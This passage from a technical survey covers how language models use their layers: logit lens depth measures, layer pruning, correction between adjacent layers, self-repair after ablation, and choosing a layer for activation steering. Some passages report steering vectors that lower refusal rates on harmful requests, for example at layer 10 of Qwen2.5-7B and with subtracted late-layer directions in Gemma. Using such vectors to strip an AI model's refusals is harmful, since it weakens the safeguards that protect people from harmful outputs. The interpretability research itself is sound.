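The exact depth of the transition depends on the measure. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, located it in three ways: where the average cosine similarity turns from negative to positive, where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the overlap in the top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. On GSM8K they obtained these values, as fractions of the total depth:

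| Instruction-tuned model | Layers | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The thresholds are arbitrary, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens measures are somewhat unstable. For another 1.5B model, the KL measure put the transition at layer 1. Even so, "the second half" is only a loose description, because in these models the cosine similarity changes sign at around 70 per cent of the depth and the prediction forms even later.

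Some late layers also make larger changes than the word "refining" suggests. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) tracked the logit lens readout for each generated token until it settled. In five of six models, more than half of the tokens settled only in the last quarter of the layers. The share was 85 per cent in gpt-oss-20B and 33 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, the exception.

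*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports an experiment that moved activations between two tasks in Pythia 6.9B. The researchers took the activation at the answer position while the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. After insertion at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. After insertion at later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". The kind of answer was therefore fixed by roughly the middle of the model, but tuned lens readouts showed the model still switching between the permitted answers after that, so late layers can decide which of them it gives.

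Researchers also disagree about whether models use more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested 20 examples at each level of difficulty and found no increase for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. Hu and colleagues found no increase either. Curth and colleagues suspected that averaging over many answer tokens had hidden the effect, so they used stories that required 2 to 10 family relations to reach a one-word answer. In some of the larger models, the logit lens showed plausible answers several layers earlier for easier stories than for harder ones. When stories were longer, models generally began combining information across tokens in earlier layers. The evidence that models adjust their use of layers to difficulty was limited in the original models and clearer in models that Curth and colleagues had trained on the task.

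Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, place the most important computation in the middle layers. They scored attention heads by how strongly their activity combines information from several heads rather than preserving what single heads already carry. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the highest-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing high-scoring heads reduced reasoning accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing the heads that mainly preserve information reduced it least.

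### Tasks that depend on a single layer

Removing a layer can severely impair a particular ability even if it barely changes average predictions. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Summaries of news articles mostly remained good, but scores on the math benchmark GSM8K and on a programming test dropped sharply when certain layers were removed. These layers differed between models.

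Long answers give errors more chances to accumulate, so the researchers also asked 200 short questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing layers near the middle still caused large drops in accuracy. Removing layer 23 from the Qwen model led to many more unbalanced parentheses in its code.

Retraining does not easily repair such damage. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers and trained the shortened model on answers from the full one. It regained about 90 per cent of its original performance on classification tests but only 63 per cent on tests that require written answers. When they trained a shortened Llama specifically on GSM8K problems, its accuracy rose from 0.9 per cent to at most 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent for the full model.

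The measured effect of removing a layer also depends on how the model is scored. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested both on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing deep layers did little harm when the score depended only on the probabilities of the given options, but removing middle and deep layers lowered scores substantially when the models had to write out an answer. Much of the early evidence that layers are dispensable, including the results on Pythia and GPT-2, comes from single next-token predictions on ordinary text, so it probably understates how much the middle layers matter.

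### Matching layers between models

If deeper models mostly take smaller steps, layers at the same relative depth should resemble each other across models. If a deeper model instead used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, it should have a group of layers that no layer of a smaller model can predict well. Csordás and colleagues fitted 1,344 linear maps, one for every pairing of a layer in Qwen2.5 1.5B with a layer in Qwen2.5 14B. Layers at equal relative depth matched best, which supports the first prediction. The experiment took 80 GPU-days, so they ran it on only this pair of models.

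*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares layers across model families. For a given text and layer, it finds the texts with the most similar activations at that layer. Layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 40 of Gemma 2 9B, which different companies trained, gave similar lists, and both layers are close to the end of their models. Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20 also gave similar lists, although the first is about a third of the way through its model and the second about halfway. Relative depth is a reasonable first guess when transferring a choice of layer to another model, but it can be off by several layers.

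### From removal to steering and editing

In the notation of the previous section, skipping layer s adds the vector −c(s) to the stream. The experiment measures how later layers respond to that vector, which is short in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. A steering vector points in a different direction and may be much longer, so layers that hardly respond to a skip may still respond strongly to steering. A skip can also understate what a layer does, because later layers may compensate for its absence or adjacent layers may have been adding vectors that oppose each other.

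A layer can be dispensable and still be a good place to intervene. A steering vector added to the output of layer 14 reaches layer 15 and all later layers, whatever layer 14 itself contributes. Middle layers are among the easiest to delete, yet Lad and colleagues cite steering and patching experiments on sentiment and truth that were most effective in the middle-layer stage they call feature engineering.

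Weight editing changes a layer's own parameters so that the layer writes something new. An MLP that normally adds little can still write a large vector when it receives the input that the edit targets. Deletion results are therefore more useful for predicting an edit's side effects than for predicting whether it will work. If deleting a layer breaks arithmetic, editing that layer's weights risks damaging arithmetic too.

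The measurements on later tokens have clearer implications for steering. If models rarely use what late layers write at earlier tokens, a vector added only to the prompt should work much better in the first half of the model than in the second. The stronger evidence for this comes from replacing the whole residual stream at a token, which removes everything specific to the token at that depth rather than just one layer's contribution. This evidence doesn't rule out an unusual vector having an effect by attracting attention in later layers. The limit on late layers also doesn't apply if the vector is still added during generation, because it then acts directly on each new prediction.

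The middle layers share a format, which suggests that a vector built at one of them should also work at its neighbours. Belrose and colleagues found a similar pattern for readouts in Pythia 12B, where a tuned lens trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest loss. Moving a steering vector by one or two layers within the middle of the model should therefore matter less than moving it to either end.

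A deletion sweep reveals only the functions that its tests measure. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 24 from the Mistral model, its task scores did not fall, but the model kept rambling after giving a valid answer.

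## How later layers counteract a change

Deleting a layer often does little damage, partly because later layers compensate for the deletion. They can weaken an added vector in the same way. In the Jacobian notation above, a layer counteracts a small change d when its response J(l)d points partly against d. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in many models each layer counteracts the output of the layer before it, even without an intervention.

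### Adjacent layers with opposing outputs

For every pair of layers, they computed the cosine similarity between the two layers' contributions c(l) to the residual stream, and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens of text. If layers only added new information or strengthened what was there, these values should be zero or positive. The values were mostly zero or positive for layers further apart, but the average for adjacent layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4.

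If two adjacent contributions have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first, so most of what a layer adds goes in other directions. Still, −0.2 is far from chance. The cosine between random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, has a standard deviation of 0.016. Real contributions occupy fewer directions than random vectors, so the researchers also compared adjacent layers' contributions at different tokens, which gave a standard deviation of 0.033.

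Five of seven model families showed the effect (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mostly in the first two thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not. Csordás and colleagues also found that most layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B partly erase what is in the residual stream. The results here also show that layers mainly erase what the layer immediately before them wrote.

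The effect develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5 per cent of training, had appeared in the middle layers by 21 per cent, and then grew stronger and spread. The architecture alone therefore does not produce it, though normalization might encourage it. Normalization rescales each layer's input, which removes information about the stream's length, so a layer may write too much and leave the next layer to correct the excess. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 also normalize what each part writes, which should reduce this problem, but both still show the effect.

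The amount of correction depends on the token. Patrawala and colleagues counted every adjacent pair with a cosine below −0.1 as a correction. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found an average of 12.4 corrections at newline tokens and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation had high counts, and the special token that opens every text had none. Each additional 1,000 tokens of preceding text added about one correction. MLPs seem to make most of the corrections, since their outputs tend to oppose both the previous layer's MLP output and the attention output before them, whereas the attention outputs of different layers tend to point in similar directions.

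### What the next layer cancels

Two layers could write opposing vectors because both respond to something earlier in the stream. To test whether the later layer responds directly to the earlier one, the researchers changed the input of layer l+1 from h(l+1) to h(l+1) + αc(l), where c(l) is layer l's contribution. Setting α to 1 doubles that contribution, and setting it to −1 removes it. As α rose from −1 to 1, the cosine between c(l) and the next layer's output fell almost linearly, so the next layer corrected larger contributions more strongly. At α = −1, the cosine became positive in some layers, mostly early ones, which means the next layer restored part of what was missing.

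They then used the Jacobian to find out which parts of a contribution the next layer opposes. They took the symmetric part of the matrix, ½(J + J′), and computed its eigenvectors. For a small change d along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the amount of d left in the stream after the layer is

(1 + λ)d

With λ = −1 the layer cancels the change, with λ = 0 it lets it pass, and with λ = 0.5 it increases it by half. (The layer may also write in other directions, which this calculation ignores.)

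In 50 cases where the next layer corrected the previous one, the eigenvalues for the 50 eigenvectors along which c(l) was largest formed two clusters, a larger one near −1 and another near 0.5. In 50 cases without correction, the eigenvalues had a single peak at 0. The correcting layer therefore opposes some directions and reinforces others, rather than shrinking the whole contribution evenly.

The fifty directions account for only slightly more than 15 per cent of the contribution's variance. The linear approximation is off by about 5 per cent for changes up to a tenth the size of c(l), and the error may be larger for a full-sized contribution. The clusters therefore show how the next layer affects small changes along the strongest directions, but they don't establish that it erases whole features of normal size.

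About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, so the next layer is likely to counteract a steering vector to some degree. The degree depends on the vector's direction, so the next layer can counteract one vector much more than another of equal length added at the same layer.

### Propose-and-reject and the size of steering doses

Patrawala and colleagues interpret these results with the propose-and-reject hypothesis, in which a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which can bring in more context through attention, removes those that don't fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only the one for millions. This would explain why numbers and newlines have high counts and why corrections become more frequent as the context grows. But the researchers state that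 they did not test the hypothesis. Their experiments identify directions in the stream but not what those directions mean, so we don't know whether the cancelled parts are wrong candidates.

They also suggest correction may explain why steering often requires very large interventions. In earlier work that they cite, effective steering required values up to ten times a feature's highest observed value. In their own scaling experiment, the correction began to weaken once the previous contribution was two or three times its normal size. Suppose the next layer cancels half of an added vector, but never more than 2 units of it. A vector of length 2 then shrinks to 1, while a vector of length 10 shrinks only to 8.

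This is plausible, but such a limit doesn't require a special correction mechanism. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that normalization keeps the response of the later layers bounded even when the vector is very large. Steering may also need large doses because most directions have little influence on the next token. Patrawala and colleagues did no steering experiments, but they propose steering along directions that the next layer does not correct, which would help test the explanation. If correction is why steering needs large doses, smaller doses should be enough along those directions.

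### Following an added vector through the model

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an added vector remains in later layers. They added concept vectors to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared the stream at each later layer with the stream from an undisturbed run. Over successive layers, the cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1, and the projection of their difference onto the added vector decayed roughly exponentially.

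Only a fall in the projection indicates that the model removed the vector, because the cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed streams also rises when the stream grows. Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 20. The cosine is then 0.89. If later layers extend the stream to a length of 80 without responding to the vector, the cosine rises to 0.99, but the projection remains 10 because the whole vector is still there.

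Even a falling projection doesn't prove that the vector's effect has gone. A layer can cancel the vector while writing its consequences in other directions. In *Chaos in reason*, for example, the total size of small displacements did not fall until near the end of the model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the shifts caused by trained steering vectors soon pointed away from the vectors that worked best at later layers, yet they concentrated around a shared direction in the second half of the model. But *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that subtracting a steering vector at a later layer removed its effect unless the subtraction came late in the network, so at least some vectors have to persist through most of the network.

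### One layer or a range of layers

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) looked for the concept that a steering vector represents, rather than for the vector itself. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct short stories and asked it to rate each one from 0 to 10 on qualities such as happiness. They trained linear probes at each layer to predict these ratings from the residual stream, and used the weights of a probe as the steering vector.

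When they added this vector at layer 8 alone, the probes detected a change in happiness at that layer, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the model's rating stayed the same. When they added vectors at layers 7 to 14, the change lasted until the output. Because each layer had its own probe, these results are better evidence that the change was removed than a projection onto the original vector would be. If the model had converted the happiness signal into the form that later layers normally use, the probes at those layers should have detected it.

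Bigelow and colleagues attribute the loss to self-repair. They may be right, but steering at eight layers also adds more in total than steering at one, and they don't report a comparison at equal total strength. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) includes one, in 105 pairs of outputs. Spreading a fixed total over several layers increased the final layer's cosine similarity with the target concept by 0.0017, a statistically clear but tiny difference. Greater total strength might therefore explain much of the advantage of steering at eight layers in the story experiment.

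The effect of steering at layers 7 to 14 persisted for 17 layers after layer 14. If every layer removed the same share of the vector, this effect should also have faded within a few layers. Correction may be concentrated in the early and middle layers, as it is in the measurements by Patrawala and colleagues. The combined vectors may also have been too large for later layers to cancel, or repeated steering may have led the model to build a more durable representation. Adding a single large vector at layer 14 would help distinguish these explanations.

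The type of vector also mattered. Steering vectors built by subtracting average activations worked at a single layer. A probe's weights are chosen to separate examples, so they don't necessarily point in the direction along which the model's activations normally differ. The next layers may make little use of such a vector or may cancel it more easily. So even in this one model, later layers don't undo every kind of steering at layer 8.

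### Self-repair after a deletion

Researchers first noticed compensation when they deleted parts of a model and the output changed less than expected. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this effect, called self-repair, for single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct token, ignoring any response in later parts of the model. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

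Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and found self-repair in several model families, mainly for heads in later layers. The self-repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between tokens. Sometimes the logit rose after the replacement. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and identified two causes.

Part of the compensation can come from the final normalization, even when no later layer responds to the change. Suppose a head supplies 0.5 of the correct token's logit of 15, and deleting the head makes the final vector about 2 per cent shorter. Normalization then scales up the remaining 14.5 by about 2 per cent, to 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure a rough guide.

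The other cause of self-repair is a small number of neurons that normally subtract part of what a head has written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, deleting the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Similarly, a layer's correction weakens when the previous layer's contribution gets smaller. But self-repair also occurs in GPT-2, where Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic opposition between adjacent layers, so the two phenomena overlap at most partly.

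Another, more speculative explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer refines an estimate of the answer in the residual stream, reducing the remaining error. If one head didn't make its usual contribution, the signal that it was needed would still be in the stream, and a later head could respond to it. Some heads write less when their own output is added back into their input, which fits this hypothesis. But later layers don't seem to compensate at all for the loss of other heads, including some that copy earlier patterns in the text.

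Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the separate causes of this counteraction on a task where the model reads a sentence about two people and must supply the name that has appeared only once. They deleted the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the difference between the two names. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by heads that normally lower the answer's logit, 0.51 from changes in all other heads and MLPs, and the rest from final normalization.

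The amount of repair depended strongly on the model. Pythia-410M fully made up for the removal of 0.5 logits of direct contribution, while Pythia-12B still lost 0.38 logits. The smaller model has 24 layers and the larger one 36, so having more layers does not guarantee more repair. The difference arises partly because the suppressing heads in the intact models lowered the answer's logit by about 1.1 in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so Pythia-12B had much less suppression to release.

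### A deletion as an uncontrolled dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that researchers studying self-repair have overlooked how large a change a deletion makes. They ask models whether statements are true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differs only in the asserted fact. In each of four instruction-tuned models, one or two neurons account for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

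Suppose that such a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The researchers place these values on a scale where λ = +1 is the normal activation for the statement and λ = −1 is the activation for its partner. If m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the partner's value minus the normal one, setting the activation to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is 2 and Δ is −2. Setting the activation to 2 gives λ = 0, which removes the difference between true and false. Setting it to zero, as many deletion experiments do, gives λ = −2, which goes past the activation for the opposite answer. If the two activations had been 2.2 and 1.8, setting the neuron to zero would have given λ = −10. The same procedure therefore gives very different values of λ on different prompts, which could account for some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed.

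Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose and measured how much each of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution had a reliable slope and followed an approximately straight line,

E(λ) = b + γλ

where b and γ are constants for that direction. In 52 cases γ was negative, so the direction's support for the verdict increased as the original signal weakened. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. A backup that switched on only after a serious loss should have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these neurons oppose the signal all the time, and that a deletion merely releases this opposition.

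The objection is strong for this task, but their claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes further than the evidence. They tested one kind of question at one answer position, and selected directions whose output favours or suppresses words related to truth. The response is also linear only for doses between −1 and +1. It levels off outside that range, where many ordinary deletions may fall.

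*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample. Three heads in GPT-2 Small contribute most to the task with two names, but deleting them lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Deleting both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Performance also falls sharply when the three heads are deleted and the backup heads identified by the paper's method are held at their normal output. Deleting other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, did not reveal the same backups, so the response depends on which heads are deleted as well as on how much damage the deletion does.

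The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because a head with a linear response can look like a dormant backup. If b = 1 and γ = −1, for example, the head contributes nothing in the intact model, where λ = 1, and contributes 1 when λ = 0. Gong and colleagues compare only the intact and the damaged model, so their method can't distinguish a linear response from a switch-like one. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose in GPT-2 Small and found that seven of the ten heads they could test responded linearly, all with negative slopes.

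### Why correction counts against early edits

Suppose every layer removes 10 per cent of an added vector. In a 32-layer model, a vector added with 26 layers left would keep 6 per cent of its size, and one added with six layers left would keep 53 per cent. Correction therefore weakens early edits more than late ones, especially if it is strongest in the first two thirds of the model. This difference may help explain why a vector added at one early layer fades, while a larger vector or one added repeatedly succeeds.

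Cancellation by later layers cannot by itself explain why late edits fail. In the joy experiment, the vector at the last layer failed even though no later layers could cancel it. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) also found that, among vectors trained to improve task performance, those near the output were less effective than those at lower and middle layers, even though they shifted the average activation at the next layer by a larger relative amount.

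Hahami and colleagues added a concept vector to one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was in. The model was right up to 88 per cent of the time when the vector was added at layer 2, but no more often than chance (10 per cent) when it was added at layer 11 or later. They argue that a vector added late leaves the model too few layers to use it, and that later layers counteract it before it can affect the answer.

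The first part is convincing. The vector was added in the middle of the prompt, so attention had to carry information about it to the answer position. In an easier version with five sentences, logit lens readouts after an injection at layer 2 identified the right sentence 28 per cent of the time at layer 4 and 72 per cent at layer 20. The second part doesn't follow, because a vector added at layer 20 passes through fewer correcting layers than one added at layer 2. The vectors also had fixed lengths, which by itself can weaken the response to late injections.

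Correction by later layers could still weaken some late edits. A single layer can cancel a vector if its eigenvalue in that direction is close to −1, and Lad and colleagues found many neurons that suppress particular tokens in the last few layers. A vector added shortly before those layers might lose much of its effect, while one added after them would not. If this were the main reason late edits fail, steering should work again at the very end of the model, but it didn't in the joy experiment.

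## Steering the same behaviour at different layers

In the joy experiment, the vector at the last layer did no better than a random one. Yet in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a vector at the last layer of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 14.3 to 29.4 per cent. The two experiments differ in how the researchers made the vector, how large it was and what they measured, and any of these differences can change which layer looks best.

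### What a steering sweep has to hold fixed

Most sweeps build a new steering vector at each layer, so they don't isolate the effect of the layer, and a poor vector can make a good layer look bad. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) show how large this problem can be in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. For each layer they tested, they calculated the directions in which a small change to the steering vector most sharply changes the probability of a target word, such as the "I" that opens "I can't help with that". Changes along these directions strongly affect the downstream layers, but the effects vary from one input to the next. The researchers then removed the part of the steering vector along the 15 sharpest directions, which was only 1 to 5 per cent of its squared length.

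At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, the original refusal vector lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 78 per cent without steering to 44 per cent. The trimmed vector, applied at the same layer and strength, raised it to 98 per cent. A sweep with the original vector would have ruled out layer 10, even though steering there works very well with the trimmed vector.

Researchers also need to steer the same tokens at every layer they compare. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) add their vector only at the last token, while the mathematics vectors are added at every token. If a sweep steers only earlier tokens, such as those of an image, late layers are at a disadvantage, because only attention in the layers that remain can carry the change to the answer.

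A sweep also needs a fluency check, because a strong vector can raise a classifier's score while ruining the text. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) discarded outputs that had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or were very improbable according to the unsteered model. At layer 20, this removed about 24 per cent of the results. Discarding outputs can distort a comparison between layers, because a layer where steering ruins most answers may still score well on the few that remain. It is therefore better to report the share of ruined outputs next to the effect.

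Gadgil and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.5 to rate the fluency, repetition and coherence of steered answers from 1 to 5, and every average was above 4.5. But the rated answers were steered at a strength of 1, while their sweep went up to 1.5.

Researchers should use one set of prompts to choose the best layer and a different set to measure the effect they report. When they compare 30 or so layers, one may score highest partly by luck.

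### How a fixed range of doses can hide a late layer

Steering strength is harder to hold fixed, because the added vector can have a constant length or be a constant share of the residual stream's length, and the two rules can favour different layers. Khan and colleagues used the same list of coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, at every layer. They steered along directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into thousands of features that are each rarely active. For each direction, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points.

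| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Directions tested | Never reached the threshold | Average coefficient for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 77% | 100 | 12% | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 85% | 100 | 27% | 3.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 48% | 75 | 3% | 4.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 86% | 100 | 46% | 4.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 47% | 300 | 0% | 6.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 72% | 300 | 0% | 6.71 |

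Testing a fixed list of coefficients could explain why nearly half the directions at layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B appear useless in these figures, even if every direction works. Suppose that each direction has a length of 1 and that refusals increase once the added vector reaches 10 per cent of the stream's length. If the stream has a length of 100, a coefficient of 10 is enough. If it has a length of 250 at a later layer, the coefficient must be 25, so a direction tested only up to 20 would be counted as a failure. Scaling the coefficients to the stream's length at each layer would remove this difference.

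Khan and colleagues also think that the late directions needed to be applied more strongly. At a coefficient of −20, the directions that had missed the threshold at layer 36 substantially reduced refusals. This only partly supports their explanation, because subtracting a direction may reduce refusals even if adding more of it would never increase them.

Growth of the stream is also unlikely to explain the results for the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. The stream grows relatively little in this model, probably too little between layers 20 and 22 to double the number of failures. The directions also differ between layers, and those at layer 22 may have been less suitable. At layer 24, steering ruined so many outputs that the researchers left the layer out of their main analysis, and a larger dose would have helped little.

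A sweep with relative doses and a fluency check could distinguish these cases. If steering at a late layer changes the behaviour at a dose of 20 per cent of the stream's length and the text stays readable, the fixed list of doses caused the earlier failure. If the text breaks down before the behaviour changes, that vector does not work at that layer.

### One trained vector for each layer

Training can set both the direction and the length of the vector separately for each layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* used reinforcement learning to do this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32. Each training run learned a single vector, which started at zero and was added to the output of one layer, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

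The model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem, and a program checked them. Each answer's advantage was its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If a correct answer earns 1 and 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. Training then changed the vector to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. The trained vector's performance estimates the best that any single fixed vector can do at that layer, which a sweep with averaged activations doesn't.

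The researchers tested the vectors on six sets of mathematics problems. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the first layer | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
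| Vectors at all layers, trained together | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Training all weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

A vector at the best layer achieved almost 90 per cent of the gain from training all the weights, and one at the first layer achieved well over half. A vector at the last layer achieved only about half of the gain in Qwen and a fifth in Llama.

Part of the gain comes from making the output less random. For these scores, the models sampled each token according to its probability, which leads to mistakes. With greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token, Llama scored 21.5 without any vector, about the same as with many of the single-layer vectors under sampling. The layer-10 vector still raised Llama's greedy score to 26.6, but the last-layer vector barely changed it, at 21.6. In Qwen, the last-layer vector raised the greedy score from 24.8 to 38.7.

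Neighbouring layers usually had similar scores, with one exception. In Qwen, the score fell from 35.5 at layer 22 to about 21 at layers 23 and 24, then rose to 38.2 at layer 25. The researchers traced the drop to the normalization at the start of layer 25. When they trained a vector for the point just after that normalization, performance largely recovered. A vector added at layer 22 goes through the same normalization, but layers 23 and 24 have responded to it by then, which may be why it does better. Someone who tests only every fourth layer could miss such a drop, or test a layer within it and wrongly conclude that the nearby layers also work poorly.

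### How the trained vectors work

Multiplying the last-layer vector by Qwen's output matrix gives the highest score to the word "To". Across 1,000 problems, adding the vector also raised Qwen's predictions of "To" more than those of any other word, mostly at the start of the answer. When the researchers added "To" to the end of each prompt instead of using the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75 per cent of the vector's gain. An answer that begins with "To" probably tends to continue with something like "To solve this problem, we need to", after which the model works through the problem.

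In Llama, the vector mainly promoted "Step", and adding that word to the prompt also helped. Under greedy decoding, adding the word worked better than the vector. The researchers suggest that the vector, which acts at every token, also disturbs the rest of the answer, whereas the added word affects only the beginning.

A vector at the second-to-last layer also passes through the attention and the MLP of the last one. In Qwen, the researchers tested these parts by adding the vector at different points:

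- If the vector skipped the last layer completely, accuracy fell to about the level of the last-layer vector.
- If it skipped only the attention part, more than half of its gain remained, so much of its additional benefit came through the MLP.
- Adding it to the queries or keys of any single attention head made little difference, but adding it to the values of one particular head closed the remaining gap.

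This last result could occur without attention moving information between tokens. A head's attention weights sum to one, so if we ignore normalization, adding the same vector to the values at every token changes the head's output by the same amount whatever those weights are. A vector trained for the point between attention and MLP scored 38.8, at least as high as the original vector. Besides "To", the second-to-last vector promoted words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", as well as line breaks and the markers that begin comments in Python code.

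In Llama, skipping the attention part preserved about 70 per cent of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest.

The mechanism is less clear for vectors at earlier layers. An early vector doesn't gradually turn into the vectors that training finds for later layers. The researchers measured how an early vector changed the residual stream at each later layer, and compared this change with the vector trained for that layer. The change caused by Qwen's layer 14 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the trained vector at layer 15, but only 0.11 with the one at layer 20.

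But two vectors can point in different directions and still have the same effect. To test this at layers 14 and 15, the researchers trained more vectors at right angles to the original ones. These scored worse, which suggests that direction matters, but the test covered only those two layers. The researchers conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

This is well supported for the last layer. By the end of the model, the average change caused by the last-layer vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 with the changes caused by the other vectors. The evidence is weaker for the other layers, because the average changes caused by their vectors all had similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. These changes still formed two groups, one for layers 0 to 17 and one for layers 18 to 26, so the vectors may reach a similar result by partly different routes.

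Still, vectors at different layers can reach similar scores through different mechanisms. Qwen's vectors at layer 4 and at the last layer both scored 38.7 under greedy decoding. If a user required every answer to begin with a particular word, the last-layer vector would probably lose most of its benefit, while the layer 4 vector might keep more of it.

### Best layers for different tasks and models

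These vectors were all for mathematics. Azizi and colleagues compared four other behaviours in three models: positive sentiment, honest disagreement with a user's misconception (the opposite of sycophancy), respectful replies to provocative prompts, and refusal of harmful requests. For this comparison they kept only the part of each vector that lay along the least sensitive directions and rescaled it to the vector's original length. They measured how often steering had the wrong effect on the first word of the answer, averaged over ten steering strengths. The table gives the layer with the lowest error rate for each behaviour and model, with the rate in brackets.

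| Behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Less sycophancy | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Less toxicity | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusal | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

Azizi and colleagues conclude that the best layer varies systematically with the task. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they tested only three layers for each combination, and not always the same three. In Mistral they tried layers 19, 20 and 21 for sycophancy and layers 8, 10 and 12 for refusal, so the best layer they found for sycophancy had to be later than the one for refusal.

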